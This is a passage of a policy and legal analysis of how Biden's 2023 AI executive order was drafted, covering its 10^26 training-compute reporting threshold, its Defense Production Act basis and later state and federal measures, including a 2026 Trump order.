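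Most of these compliments came from colleagues and employers when Kelly took a new job or won an award, and people have little reason to be exact on such occasions. The narrower claim that she led on the economic and domestic sections is safer, and it matches what she could explain in detail. On the podcast she argued that training a recent large model could cost more than $100 million, that such costs might shut out small firms, and that a few big companies would then entrench themselves. The order addressed these concerns with a pilot scheme to give researchers and small developers computing power and data, and an instruction for agencies to consider competition when they regulate AI. A few days later OMB published draft guidance with a similar paragraph on government purchasing. These measures were much smaller than the problem, and Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive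 Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, note that one of those for small businesses was worth up to $2 million, a fiftieth of Kelly's figure for a single model.

Landers and Barr report that the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security took the lead in developing recommendations on national security. Outsiders such as the think tank RAND also supplied drafts. The order's longest section, on safety and security, has eight parts. Buchanan had spent his career on technology and security, so he is the most likely White House author of this section, though none of these accounts says he wrote it.

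In one provision of the order, senior staff assigned work to themselves. It required the national security adviser, Sullivan, and the deputy chief of staff for policy, Reed, to lead the drafting of a national security memorandum on AI. When a president gives his own staff an assignment, they may well have asked for it. Buchanan told CSIS that a similar assignment in the memorandum, a study of AI's energy needs, was "the tasking that we gave to ourselves," then added that the president had given it to them.

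Large parts of the order still have no named author. The provisions on visas for AI specialists, for example, assigned tasks to the State Department and Homeland Security, whose officials could have written the provisions, commented on them or only received them.

### Review by the departments and the last meeting

The order assigned 150 tasks, so the draft must have gone to many offices for the usual review. Their comments are not public, but the final wording may reflect some of them. For example, the order only encourages independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to act, since they do not take instructions from the White House in the way that departments do. Kelly used the same word when she described the passage on the commission. Lawyers must have chosen that wording, though it is not clear which ones.

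The order is also tentative about critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. Homeland Security had to turn NIST's voluntary advice on AI risks into safety guidelines for the owners of that infrastructure. Sullivan and the head of OMB then had to work with agencies to consider making the guidelines compulsory. Orders often use "consider" when departments could not agree to do something, but the word may have been in the first draft.

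Biden went through the text with his aides for 70 minutes on Thursday 26 October, while he was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas, and the election of a new Speaker of the House. Boak and O'Brien write that the session was meant to review and finalise the order. He signed it four days later, which left time to change the wording but hardly any to add new policy, and no aide has identified a change he made.

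### Obama's part

The ABC report describes Obama's conversations and advice about AI, although its headline refers to him helping to draft the order. An aide to Obama told Landers and Barr that Obama had met leaders of AI companies and pressed them on national security, bias and discrimination. He also spoke to academics, advocates and members of Congress, including Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. According to a White House official, Obama and Biden discussed AI over lunch in June and talked regularly. Zients called Obama's advice "critical".

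The aides' account is plausible, since Obama's White House had published a report on AI in 2016 and many of Biden's staff, including Reed and Kelly, had worked in Obama's administration. But while they described him meeting executives, none identified a sentence he wrote, a measure he proposed or a version of the text he read. They also had something to gain from the story, since it made Obama look still influential and Biden well advised. The evidence supports calling Obama an intermediary who could get chief executives on the telephone, but does not show whether the order would have been different without him.

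### Harris, Raimondo and the AI Safety Institute

Kamala Harris contributed mostly by bringing people together before the order, at her May and July meetings, and by presenting it abroad afterwards. Two days after the signing, she was in Britain for Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit. In a speech in London, she announced that the United States would set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and develop ways of measuring their risks.

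The order does not mention the institute. Raimondo's Commerce Department created it inside NIST to help with the work the order had given the department. It did so at Biden's direction, according to its press release, which does not mention Harris. No public account establishes who first suggested an institute. Because neither a statute nor the order had created the institute, its future depended on whoever ran the Commerce Department.

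Raimondo had more to do with the substance. Her department helped lead on the security recommendations before the signing and was given the most work afterwards. Within 90 days it had to start collecting reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters. Within 270 days it had to produce guidelines on safe development and red-teaming, and consult the public on models whose weights anyone can download. In February 2024 she appointed Kelly, a White House policy lawyer, as the institute's director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer, in charge of the technical programme. Tabassi was a senior NIST scientist who had led the work on the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies.

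Under Kelly, the US AI Safety Institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty* reported that she left after about a year, soon after Trump revoked the order. Trump's administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### How unusual this was

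Presidents' orders are mostly drafted outside the White House. For *By Executive Order* (2021), the political scientist Rudalevige used the files of OMB and its predecessor to trace the origins of 544 orders, randomly sampled from the nearly 5,850 that presidents issued between 1937 and 2004. *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration*, a law professor's review of the book in Notice & Comment, reports that departments and agencies did most of the work on about six orders in ten, and that between 44% and 49% came almost entirely from agencies outside the president's own offices. Rosenblum, in *Pluralizing the Executive*, says the president's staff drove only about 20% by themselves.

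Rudalevige explains the pattern by comparing a president to a firm that can make a component or buy it. Letting an agency write the order, the equivalent of buying, takes less effort when the subject is technical or routine and the agency is competent and loyal. Writing it in the White House takes less effort when the order cuts across many agencies, reorganises the government or serves one of the president's main priorities. White House staff also lead more often on significant orders, especially those that pre-empt action by Congress.

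Biden's order had most of the features that make the White House more likely to lead the drafting. It covered dozens of agencies, the president had called the subject a priority, and Congress had not legislated. But much of the safety section was highly technical, and the departments seem to have done more of the work there. Central management was therefore unusual for an executive order in general but fairly ordinary for one of this kind. Rudalevige's sample ends in 2004, so some caution is warranted, though he found only a slight shift towards White House drafting over the decades it covers.

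Rudalevige's figures don't support the claims that this order went through unusually fast. The orders in his sample took a median of 33 days and a mean of 76. This one was signed 132 days after the San Francisco meeting, when officials were already talking about executive orders. The comparison is rough, because outsiders don't know when the drafting began and few orders are anywhere near as long. Agencies can also stop an order altogether. Of the 237 unissued orders Rudalevige found, opposition from the bureaucracy had ended 37%, more than any other cause.

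Biden seems to have been involved unusually early. Tara Leigh Grove, a law professor who interviewed officials from four administrations, concluded that presidents generally stay out of the process until a final draft is ready to sign. Biden reviewed the draft at that stage, on 26 October, but if his aides' accounts are accurate, he had also questioned scientists, executives and his Cabinet over the previous six months.

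### Whether agencies met the deadlines

In December 2024 Buchanan told CSIS that the administration had completed "100 percent of those deliverables on time". The White House had made the same claim all year. In January, Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) reported that agencies had met every 90-day target.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) reports which of the order's tasks had been implemented at the 90-day point, using evidence available by 8 February. The researchers marked a task as implemented only if public evidence, such as an agency announcement or independent reporting, showed that it was fully complete. The White House's own fact sheet was not enough. They did a second check at 180 days.

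| Deadline | Tasks due that the White House called complete | Fully confirmed by Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (28 January 2024) | 21 | 11 (52%) |
| 180 days (27 April 2024) | 69 | 49 (71%) |

The first figure is low because the researchers could not fully confirm ten of the tasks at 90 days. They found substantial progress on eight of these and no conclusive evidence either way on two. Agencies had good reason to withhold some of the information. Homeland Security had not published its assessments of the risks to critical infrastructure, which could have helped an attacker, and the Commerce Department had not disclosed what AI companies had reported to it. Other gaps had no such justification. The Transportation Department was supposed to have set up a working group on AI, but the researchers could find nothing about it beyond the fact sheet.

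The tracker therefore shows that an outsider had to take about three claims in ten on trust at the half-year point, not that agencies missed deadlines. Stanford HAI last updated the tasks' status on 18 June 2024, before the deadlines at 270 and 365 days, so the tracker does not cover the later part of Buchanan's claim.

Whether one of the later tasks was done on time depends on what the task was. The order allowed 270 days, until 26 July 2024, for drafting the national security memorandum, which Buchanan named as one of the deliverables in the same answer. Biden signed the memorandum in October, three months after the deadline, but if the task was to give him a draft, his staff may well have met it. Buchanan's figure is best read as the administration's own assessment, probably close to the truth for work started and less certain for work finished.

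### The order of June 2026

Donald Trump's staff tried to produce an AI order in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before release. By the time a draft leaked, the vetting had become voluntary, and officials could have up to 90 days to examine a powerful model early. The White House invited company leaders to a signing on 21 May but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning without telling the officials involved.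 Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary system could harden into a licensing regime and help China. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

He issued it on 2 June with much the same text but cut the period of early access to 30 days. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the cut as a probable compromise between officials worried about security and those closer to the technology industry. It also notes that most of the leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's centre test their models, so the order changed little in practice. The Treasury Department, whose secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for action, took charge of a new clearing house for software flaws, with the agencies that had more expertise in cybersecurity as consultants. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, received a role in deciding which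 models the scheme covers.

The people who drafted the 2026 order had expertise and the support of a cabinet secretary, but the review period was still cut by two-thirds after one call from a man who had left his post. Their weakness was that the president had never committed himself to the policy. In 2023 the drafters worked for the chief of staff, who met colleagues about AI every week, and Biden had spent months on the subject before he saw the final text. A last-minute objection would have had to overcome all of that. Biden may have heard such an objection too, since a failed appeal leaves less evidence than a cancelled ceremony. A politician's backing also protects a measure only while that politician is in office, and Trump revoked the 2023 order on the first day of his second term.

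### The order at each stage

Technical advisers inside OSTP and outside government raised the issue first, but for a long time they could not make it a top priority. ChatGPT helped their case more than any memo, and Prabhakar made good use of it. Biden and Zients then made every department take the issue seriously.

The proposals came from many places. Commerce and Homeland Security led on security, while Kelly and the National Economic Council led on competition and other domestic matters. This stage is the least documented for the order as a whole. For most of the 150 tasks, no public source identifies who first suggested them.

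White House staff drafted the text under Reed, with Kelly and Buchanan as the most likely principal authors. They had help from departments and outsiders, though only the drafts could show how much each contributed. Between them they knew AI, security, economics and the law, and writing the order required knowledge of more than one of these subjects.

Biden made the final decision, but Reed and Zients must have settled most questions before the 26 October meeting, because its 70 minutes allowed about 28 seconds for each task in the order. The departments carried out the order, especially Commerce, where NIST's scientists ended up doing more of the work than the president's aides did.

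## The 10^26 reporting threshold and its legal basis

Most of the order's 150 tasks were for federal bodies, but Section 4.2 applied to private companies. It required anyone developing a very large AI model or owning a very large computing cluster to report to the Commerce Department. The threshold for models was 10^26 operations of training compute, and choosing that number took some knowledge of how companies train AI. The legal authority to require the reports came from the Defense Production Act.

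### What companies had to report

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report continuously on three subjects. They had to describe any current or planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to say who owned and held the model's weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to provide the results of red-team tests and describe what they had done to make the model safer.

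Until NIST had written guidance for those tests, companies had to report any they had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to obtain or use biological weapons, and whether it could find and exploit software flaws, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The July commitments list the same four subjects in the same sequence, followed by societal risks such as bias, which the drafters left out of this requirement. The overlap supports Buchanan's claim that the executive order built on the commitments.

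*Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, an analysis published in the newsletter Understanding AI the day after the signing, said that red-team testing would be mandatory for models larger than GPT-4. The interim text was weaker. It required companies to report the results of "any" testing they had conducted, so a company that ran no tests would have had no results to report. The clause on later tests, under NIST's guidance, might have implied a duty to run them, but it did not explicitly impose one.

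Section 4.2 also did not require companies to get a licence or other permission before starting a training run, and it gave Commerce no power to block a release, however alarming the test results. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* nevertheless warned of a "backdoor licensing regime". This is wrong as a description of the text but more reasonable as a prediction, since a government that knows about every large training run is better placed to restrict them later.

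In principle, the reporting duty covered "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and are useful in many contexts. A model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model was covered even if it had safeguards that stopped ordinary users from reaching these abilities.

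The trouble with this definition is that nobody can be sure whether a model meets it until the model exists. The drafters therefore added numerical limits, to apply until Commerce set its own:

- For a model, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training. (Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a much lower limit, 10^23.)
- For a cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI, in a set of machines in a single data centre, connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second.

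A floating-point operation is an addition or multiplication on numbers that can have a fractional part. The networking condition exists because chips training one model have to exchange results constantly. A building full of poorly connected machines may have the same total speed but be of little use for a single enormous training run.

Companies, individuals and other organisations that owned clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves.

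Biden's order set these numbers only temporarily. It required the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, to define the technical conditions, after consulting the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the director of national intelligence, and then to keep updating them. She could have raised or lowered the limit without going back to the president.

Another part of section 4.2 told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The interim test there was narrower, because it required both a model over 10^26 operations and a cluster that met the order's limit for clusters. This part also had a different legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions once he has declared an emergency.

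### Operations, chips and dollars

Researchers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the model makes its prediction using roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

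Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. The same model would cross it with a little over 33 trillion tokens.

Even this simple calculation depends on how operations are counted. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition together, and a company that counted the pair as one operation could have halved its total. The order does not address this, but Commerce specified in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) that the pair counts as two.

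OpenAI has never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. Understanding AI cited a rumoured figure of about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would put the reporting threshold at five times the compute of the best-known model of the day. According to the newsletter, no released model was known to have exceeded the threshold.

People easily confuse the order's two limits because 10^26 is a total number of operations, while the limit for clusters is a speed. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press story, wrongly describes 10^26 as a number of operations per second. A cluster at the order's limit performs 10^20 operations per second, so at full theoretical speed it would take a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to reach 10^26. No cluster trains at full theoretical speed, and at 40% of it, a typical assumption for an efficient run, training would take 29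 days. The cluster could therefore train about a dozen such models a year. Anyone who had to report a cluster had the means to train a reportable model within a month or so, which gave Commerce a way to check whether developers were leaving things out of their reports.

The number of chips needed to reach this threshold depends on which chip speed is used in the calculation. Nvidia's H100 was the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order. It runs faster when it stores each number in fewer bits, and Nvidia also advertises a higher speed with "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that is of little use in training.

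| How the speed is measured | One H100, operations per second | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, no sparsity | 0.99 × 10^15 | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit numbers, no sparsity | 1.98 × 10^15 | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit numbers, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | about 25,300 |

The order does not specify the precision or whether sparsity counts, so the owner of 30,000 H100s could have argued either way about whether to report. Commerce's proposed rule excluded sparsity, which removed the last row of the table, but it did not specify whether to use 8-bit or 16-bit precision.

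In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in March 2024 the cost of a training run at the 10^26 threshold. With H100s at $2 an hour, 8-bit numbers and 40% efficiency, the run would take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost about $70 million. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and breakdowns, for a total of $104 million. Before that allowance, the same run would cost $119 million on older A100 chips, or about $140 million on H100s with 16-bit numbers. These figures exclude salaries, data and preliminary experiments, so a company needed to spend well over $100 million to reach the reporting threshold.

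### The case for counting compute

The amount of computing used in training is one of the few measures available to a regulator that wants to know about dangerous models before their release. A company has to plan its computing months ahead, so it can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test and there are no users to count.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, makes the fullest case for using training compute as the measure. Compute is essential to training and hard to dispute, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards. It also tracks performance. As developers increase compute along with data and parameters, a model's errors on text it has not seen fall fairly smoothly. Practical abilities also improve, but less predictably. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, could hardly do arithmetic until performance jumped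 at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring rather than sudden changes in the models. Either way, a compute figure does not show exactly what a model will be able to do, which is a reason to ask for test results as well.

The other advantage of a high threshold is that almost no one has to report. In September 2024 Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them large and rich. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours of work a year in total. If there were 15 companies, each would spend about 330 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. A university laboratory or a start-up adapting someone else's model would not have had to report.

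Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote a 2024 bill with the same threshold, argued that 10^26 also spared models already on the market, which developers had tested for highly hazardous capabilities without finding any. His argument explains why someone might set the threshold above GPT-4. It doesn't explain why the threshold should be five times GPT-4's training compute instead of two or ten times, a choice that simply reflects the convenience of a power of ten.

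### What compute misses

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the AI company Cohere's non-profit research arm, wrote in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, told the Associated Press that the threshold had been set in good faith but was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models. Jernite also thought models with a larger effect on society should meet a higher standard, and the number of people a model affects has little to do with how it was trained.

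Smaller models pose a serious problem for the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that, every nine months, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute. At that pace, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, less than a third of GPT-4's rumoured total. A company could then build a model as capable as the ones the drafters were worried about while staying well below the threshold.

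Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold set at five times GPT-4's training compute gave only about a year's margin. If the threshold stays fixed, dangerous models fall below it as algorithms improve, and ordinary ones rise above it as budgets grow. Commerce had the power to revise the threshold, but no single revision could fix both problems. In its proposed rule, the department expected updates to hold down the number of companies covered, which suggests it was thinking of raising the threshold. That would have exempted even more of the efficient small models from reporting.

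Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. They leave out fine-tuning and other later work, which can add a good deal of ability for little compute. The European Union counts all of it. Commerce's rule defined training to include later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it applied the threshold to "any AI model training run", so a company might have argued that two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model did not add up to a reportable one. Neither the order nor the rule counts the compute a model uses while answering questions.

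The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast what would happen if curing cancer required a model of that size. This is a good argument against a ban, but it has little force against section 4.2, which would have let the company train the model and only required it to file reports.

The harm from an imprecise threshold depends on what the threshold is for. If crossing it triggers a report, wrongly including a model wastes a few hundred hours, and missing one leaves the government no worse informed than before. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, accepted that such limits did not capture exactly what they should, but said this was a poor argument for governments doing nothing. That seems right for reporting, but it would be a weaker defence of a law that used compute alone to decide who may release a model. The law journal article itself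 recommends compute only as a first filter, followed by closer scrutiny.

### Models and laws since 2023

In September 2024, the Commerce Department still thought the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The first model widely believed to have passed it is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3's training took between 4 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations, and that its successor, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, also released in February 2025, probably passed the threshold too. These are outside estimates because the leading companies seldom publish their training compute.

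Trump revoked the order a few weeks before either model came out, but both companies must have been training the models while it was in force. Section 4.2 covered planned and ongoing training as well as finished models, so the companies may have filed reports on them, though the public has not seen any.

The 10^26 threshold has outlasted the order. California's legislature passed Wiener's bill, SB 1047, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A milder California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts fine-tuning and other later modifications towards the total. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

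The European Union set a lower threshold, which GPT-4 would have exceeded. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. Clark estimated that a training run of that size cost about $10 million in early 2024, and predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected.

### The power to demand information

Section 4.2 says that Commerce should act "in accordance with the Defense Production Act" but does not say which part. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, concluded from the order's wording and Commerce's later statements that the drafters meant section 705. Commerce's proposed rule confirmed this.

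Congress passed the Act during the Korean War, and three of its titles remain in force. Title I lets the president prioritise government contracts over other customers' orders and, at the extreme, allocate goods. Title III lets him fund new production. Title VII contains various other powers, including section 705, which entitles him to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from any person, as he thinks necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The section explicitly covers information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

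Congress has widened the Act's definition of "national defence" several times, and it now includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

For this purpose section 705 had practical advantages over other laws. Presidents had already delegated the power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security regularly used it to survey industries that matter to defence. Because the section includes the words "or otherwise", the bureau could send out a questionnaire without first writing a regulation. The law also keeps the answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Export controls deal with goods, software and knowledge going to foreigners, and consumer protection law deals with deception and unfair practices, so neither gives the government an obvious way to ask an American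 company which models it plans to train.

### Commerce's survey and its proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

On 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent system. Every quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any training run over 10^26 operations, or any new cluster over the cluster limit, that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to reply to any request for clarification. A company that stopped doing reportable work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

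The bureau kept the threshold for models but changed the one for clusters. It raised the networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower clusters. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. Under the order's wording, a company could have avoided reporting by splitting its chips between two buildings with a fast link between them, and presumably someone at the bureau, or someone advising it, had noticed this. Only people who know the technology would think to change such details, and the officials who changed them worked in the department, not the White House.

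The public had until 11 October to comment. The proposal was not final in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Two months later Trump revoked the order the rule was supposed to carry out.

### Whether the Act allowed it

Critics argued from the start that Congress had never meant the Act for this. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024), Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, gave a House subcommittee three reasons. He said that the Act exists to increase production for defence, that the president could not pre-empt Congress, which was considering dozens of AI bills, and that the Act is an emergency power and there was no emergency.

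The weakest objection is that the Defense Production Act applies only in emergencies. The Act's statement of policy covers peacetime as well, and section 705 does not require the president to declare an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI called this argument legally dubious, along with the claim that a law about production cannot support a reporting rule. The objection about Congress is not decisive either, because a pending bill does not suspend a power that an earlier Congress granted. The rule's legal basis therefore depends on how far the earlier grant extends.

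Chilson's better argument was that the order didn't fit the Act's purpose, which is to protect the ability of American industry to supply what defence needs. The order never mentioned a shortage of AI, and it described AI as advancing quickly. Ashley Mehra, then a law student at Yale, developed this argument in detail in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025). She pointed out that section 705 allows the president to gather information only to enforce or administer the Act, and that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible things such as minerals, pipelines and ventilators. A court might ask for a clear connection between the reports and the Act's aims. It might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in vague statutory language.

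Mehra's description of the order is less convincing. She argues that it rested on vague social concerns, but the passages she quotes about bias, fraud and labelling come from its opening sections. The reporting duty has its own definition of a dangerous model, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. She also suggests that the costs could be economically significant but gives no figure. Commerce's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for the whole industry comes to $1 million at a generous $200 an hour.

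She also concedes that a president could probably use the Act to make AI companies disclose security weaknesses, if he presented this as protection against foreign adversaries and tied it to specific defence needs. Much of the dispute is therefore about the order's stated justification, which is very brief in section 4.2.

Commerce gave the missing explanation in a proposed rule in September 2024. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already use AI, so the government has to know how many American companies can supply advanced models, whether those models are reliable enough for military use and how well they resist attack. Collecting this information is close to an ordinary industry survey. Commerce justified the questions about biological weapons by arguing that defence suppliers must prepare for enemies who use AI. This argument is weaker, though the Act's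 definition of national defence includes homeland security.

The strongest evidence against the administration's position is how section 705 had been used before. Earlier surveys had each covered an industry at a single point in time, and Commerce had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Section 4.2 required reports indefinitely. The Institute for Law & AI, which thought the critics mostly wrong on the law, still found this unusual and potentially troubling. It noted that when the Act was renewed in 1992, President George H. W. Bush had objected that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". A Lawfare article similarly argued that Title VII was meant to have a marginal role, which was inconsistent with using it to govern advanced AI. On balance, the January 2024 survey was probably lawful, but a quarterly duty with no end date would have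 been more open to challenge.

Nobody had sued by the time the Institute wrote its memo. The companies had little reason to, since they had publicly promised to do most of the testing, the answers were confidential, and a lawsuit would have cost more than the paperwork.

The National Taxpayers Union doubted that AI had much to do with national defence, and noted that no model could yet match a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models reached that standard in 2025. In February 2026 Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms, after the company refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which can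 compel a company to accept contracts. That is a much stronger measure than Biden's request for information, which Republicans had called overreach. Rozenshtein also notes that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI.

The power depends on Congress renewing the Defense Production Act. Most of the Act was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend it to 2031, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. At least some of the Act's powers remained usable after September, since CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported in October on a plan to use the Act's funding to increase fuel production.

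### Who chose the Act

Biden made the formal decision by signing the order, and no drafter has been named as choosing section 705. The circumstances suggest that the choice came from lawyers, and particularly from Commerce. Its Bureau of Industry and Security had the delegated power, the staff and an approved process for industry surveys, so its officials would have thought of section 705 sooner than most. Landers and Barr report that Commerce and Homeland Security led on the national security recommendations, which is consistent with this. Buchanan had also worked on chip export controls, which the same bureau enforces.

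The White House had also used the Act before. Biden had invoked it for vaccines and infant formula, and in March 2023 he used Title III to support American production of circuit boards and chip packaging. A White House lawyer looking for a way to require information from AI companies without going through Congress would already have had the Act in mind. An AI expert could say what the government should ask developers, but would have needed a lawyer at the White House or Commerce to find the legal authority to require answers.

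## Who proposed the threshold, and the dispute over outside influence

Lawyers probably found the legal power to demand reports from AI companies, but people who studied AI came up with the idea of selecting those companies by computing power. Some of these people were working in the White House by 2021. Two former White House officials had since moved to RAND, a non-profit research organisation that advises the government, and RAND helped with the order. RAND had accepted millions of dollars from a charity whose main donor had invested in Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz and other critics concluded that the AI industry was shaping its own rules through people it had helped to place in government.

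### From chips to training runs

In the summer of 2020 Ben Buchanan published an article in Foreign Affairs called "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong". He told ChinaTalk that he had argued Washington should focus on computing power instead of data. Many commentators then thought data was the scarce ingredient in AI, which seemed to favour China because it had so many internet users. Between 2018 and 2020, Buchanan had become convinced that computing power mattered more. The best technical evidence he cited was a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, which measured how much AI models improved as developers used more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that May, gave him a working example.

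If Buchanan was right, governments had more control over AI than they realised. Anyone can copy data and send it abroad in minutes, but advanced chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make and that have to be shipped.

Buchanan and his colleagues on the NSC staff applied this reasoning to exports first. Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope", Buchanan said. In a September 2022 speech, Sullivan said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, and the administration introduced the chip controls the next month. It justified them by pointing first to nuclear weapons and code-breaking, which use the same chips, and then to very powerful AI. Officials could therefore support the policy even if they thought Buchanan's forecasts of AI transforming the world were fanciful.

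The milder version that Sullivan accepted differed from Buchanan's mainly on the machines that make chips. The foreign direct product rule lets Washington restrict some foreign goods made with American technology. The administration used this rule for chips but chose to negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese governments over the machines. The drafters also picked a technical limit that they soon had to change. In 2023 they added one based on performance density, which is roughly a chip's speed relative to its size, and Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would use that measure from the start if he could do it again. The people who set the order's limits, a year after the original chip limit, had this recent example of how soon a technical threshold can need changing.

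The order applied the same premise to American companies. In 2022 the government limited which chips Chinese buyers could get, and in 2023 it began asking American developers how many operations they performed with theirs. The same Commerce Department bureau administered both policies. But this does not show that Buchanan proposed the reporting threshold, because anyone who had read the research on computing power could have had the idea, and several people outside government published versions of it.

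### RAND and the number

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, led White House policy on technology and national security at the NSC and OSTP before he joined RAND in July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which he submitted for a congressional hearing. Earlier, he ran IARPA, the intelligence services' research agency, and was the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had also worked at IARPA, OSTP and the NSC. Both men therefore knew how the White House drafts policy, which is unusual among outside experts.

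RAND's public proposals became more specific during 2023. In March, Matheny (2023) suggested eight actions to a Senate committee in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*. One was to treat AI hardware as critical infrastructure and consider tracking where it went and what people used it for. He did not suggest a threshold.

He named a specific threshold on 22 June, according to the transcript in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He said companies should have to report very large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, "such as those involving over 10 to the 26th operations". This was two days after Biden met AI experts in San Francisco and 130 days before Biden signed the order.

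In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, his 19 September testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Alstott (2023) gave the same figure and explained that it was "several times larger than any AI system made before". His explanation is the clearest from anyone involved in drafting the order, but he did not argue that models became dangerous at 10^26 operations.

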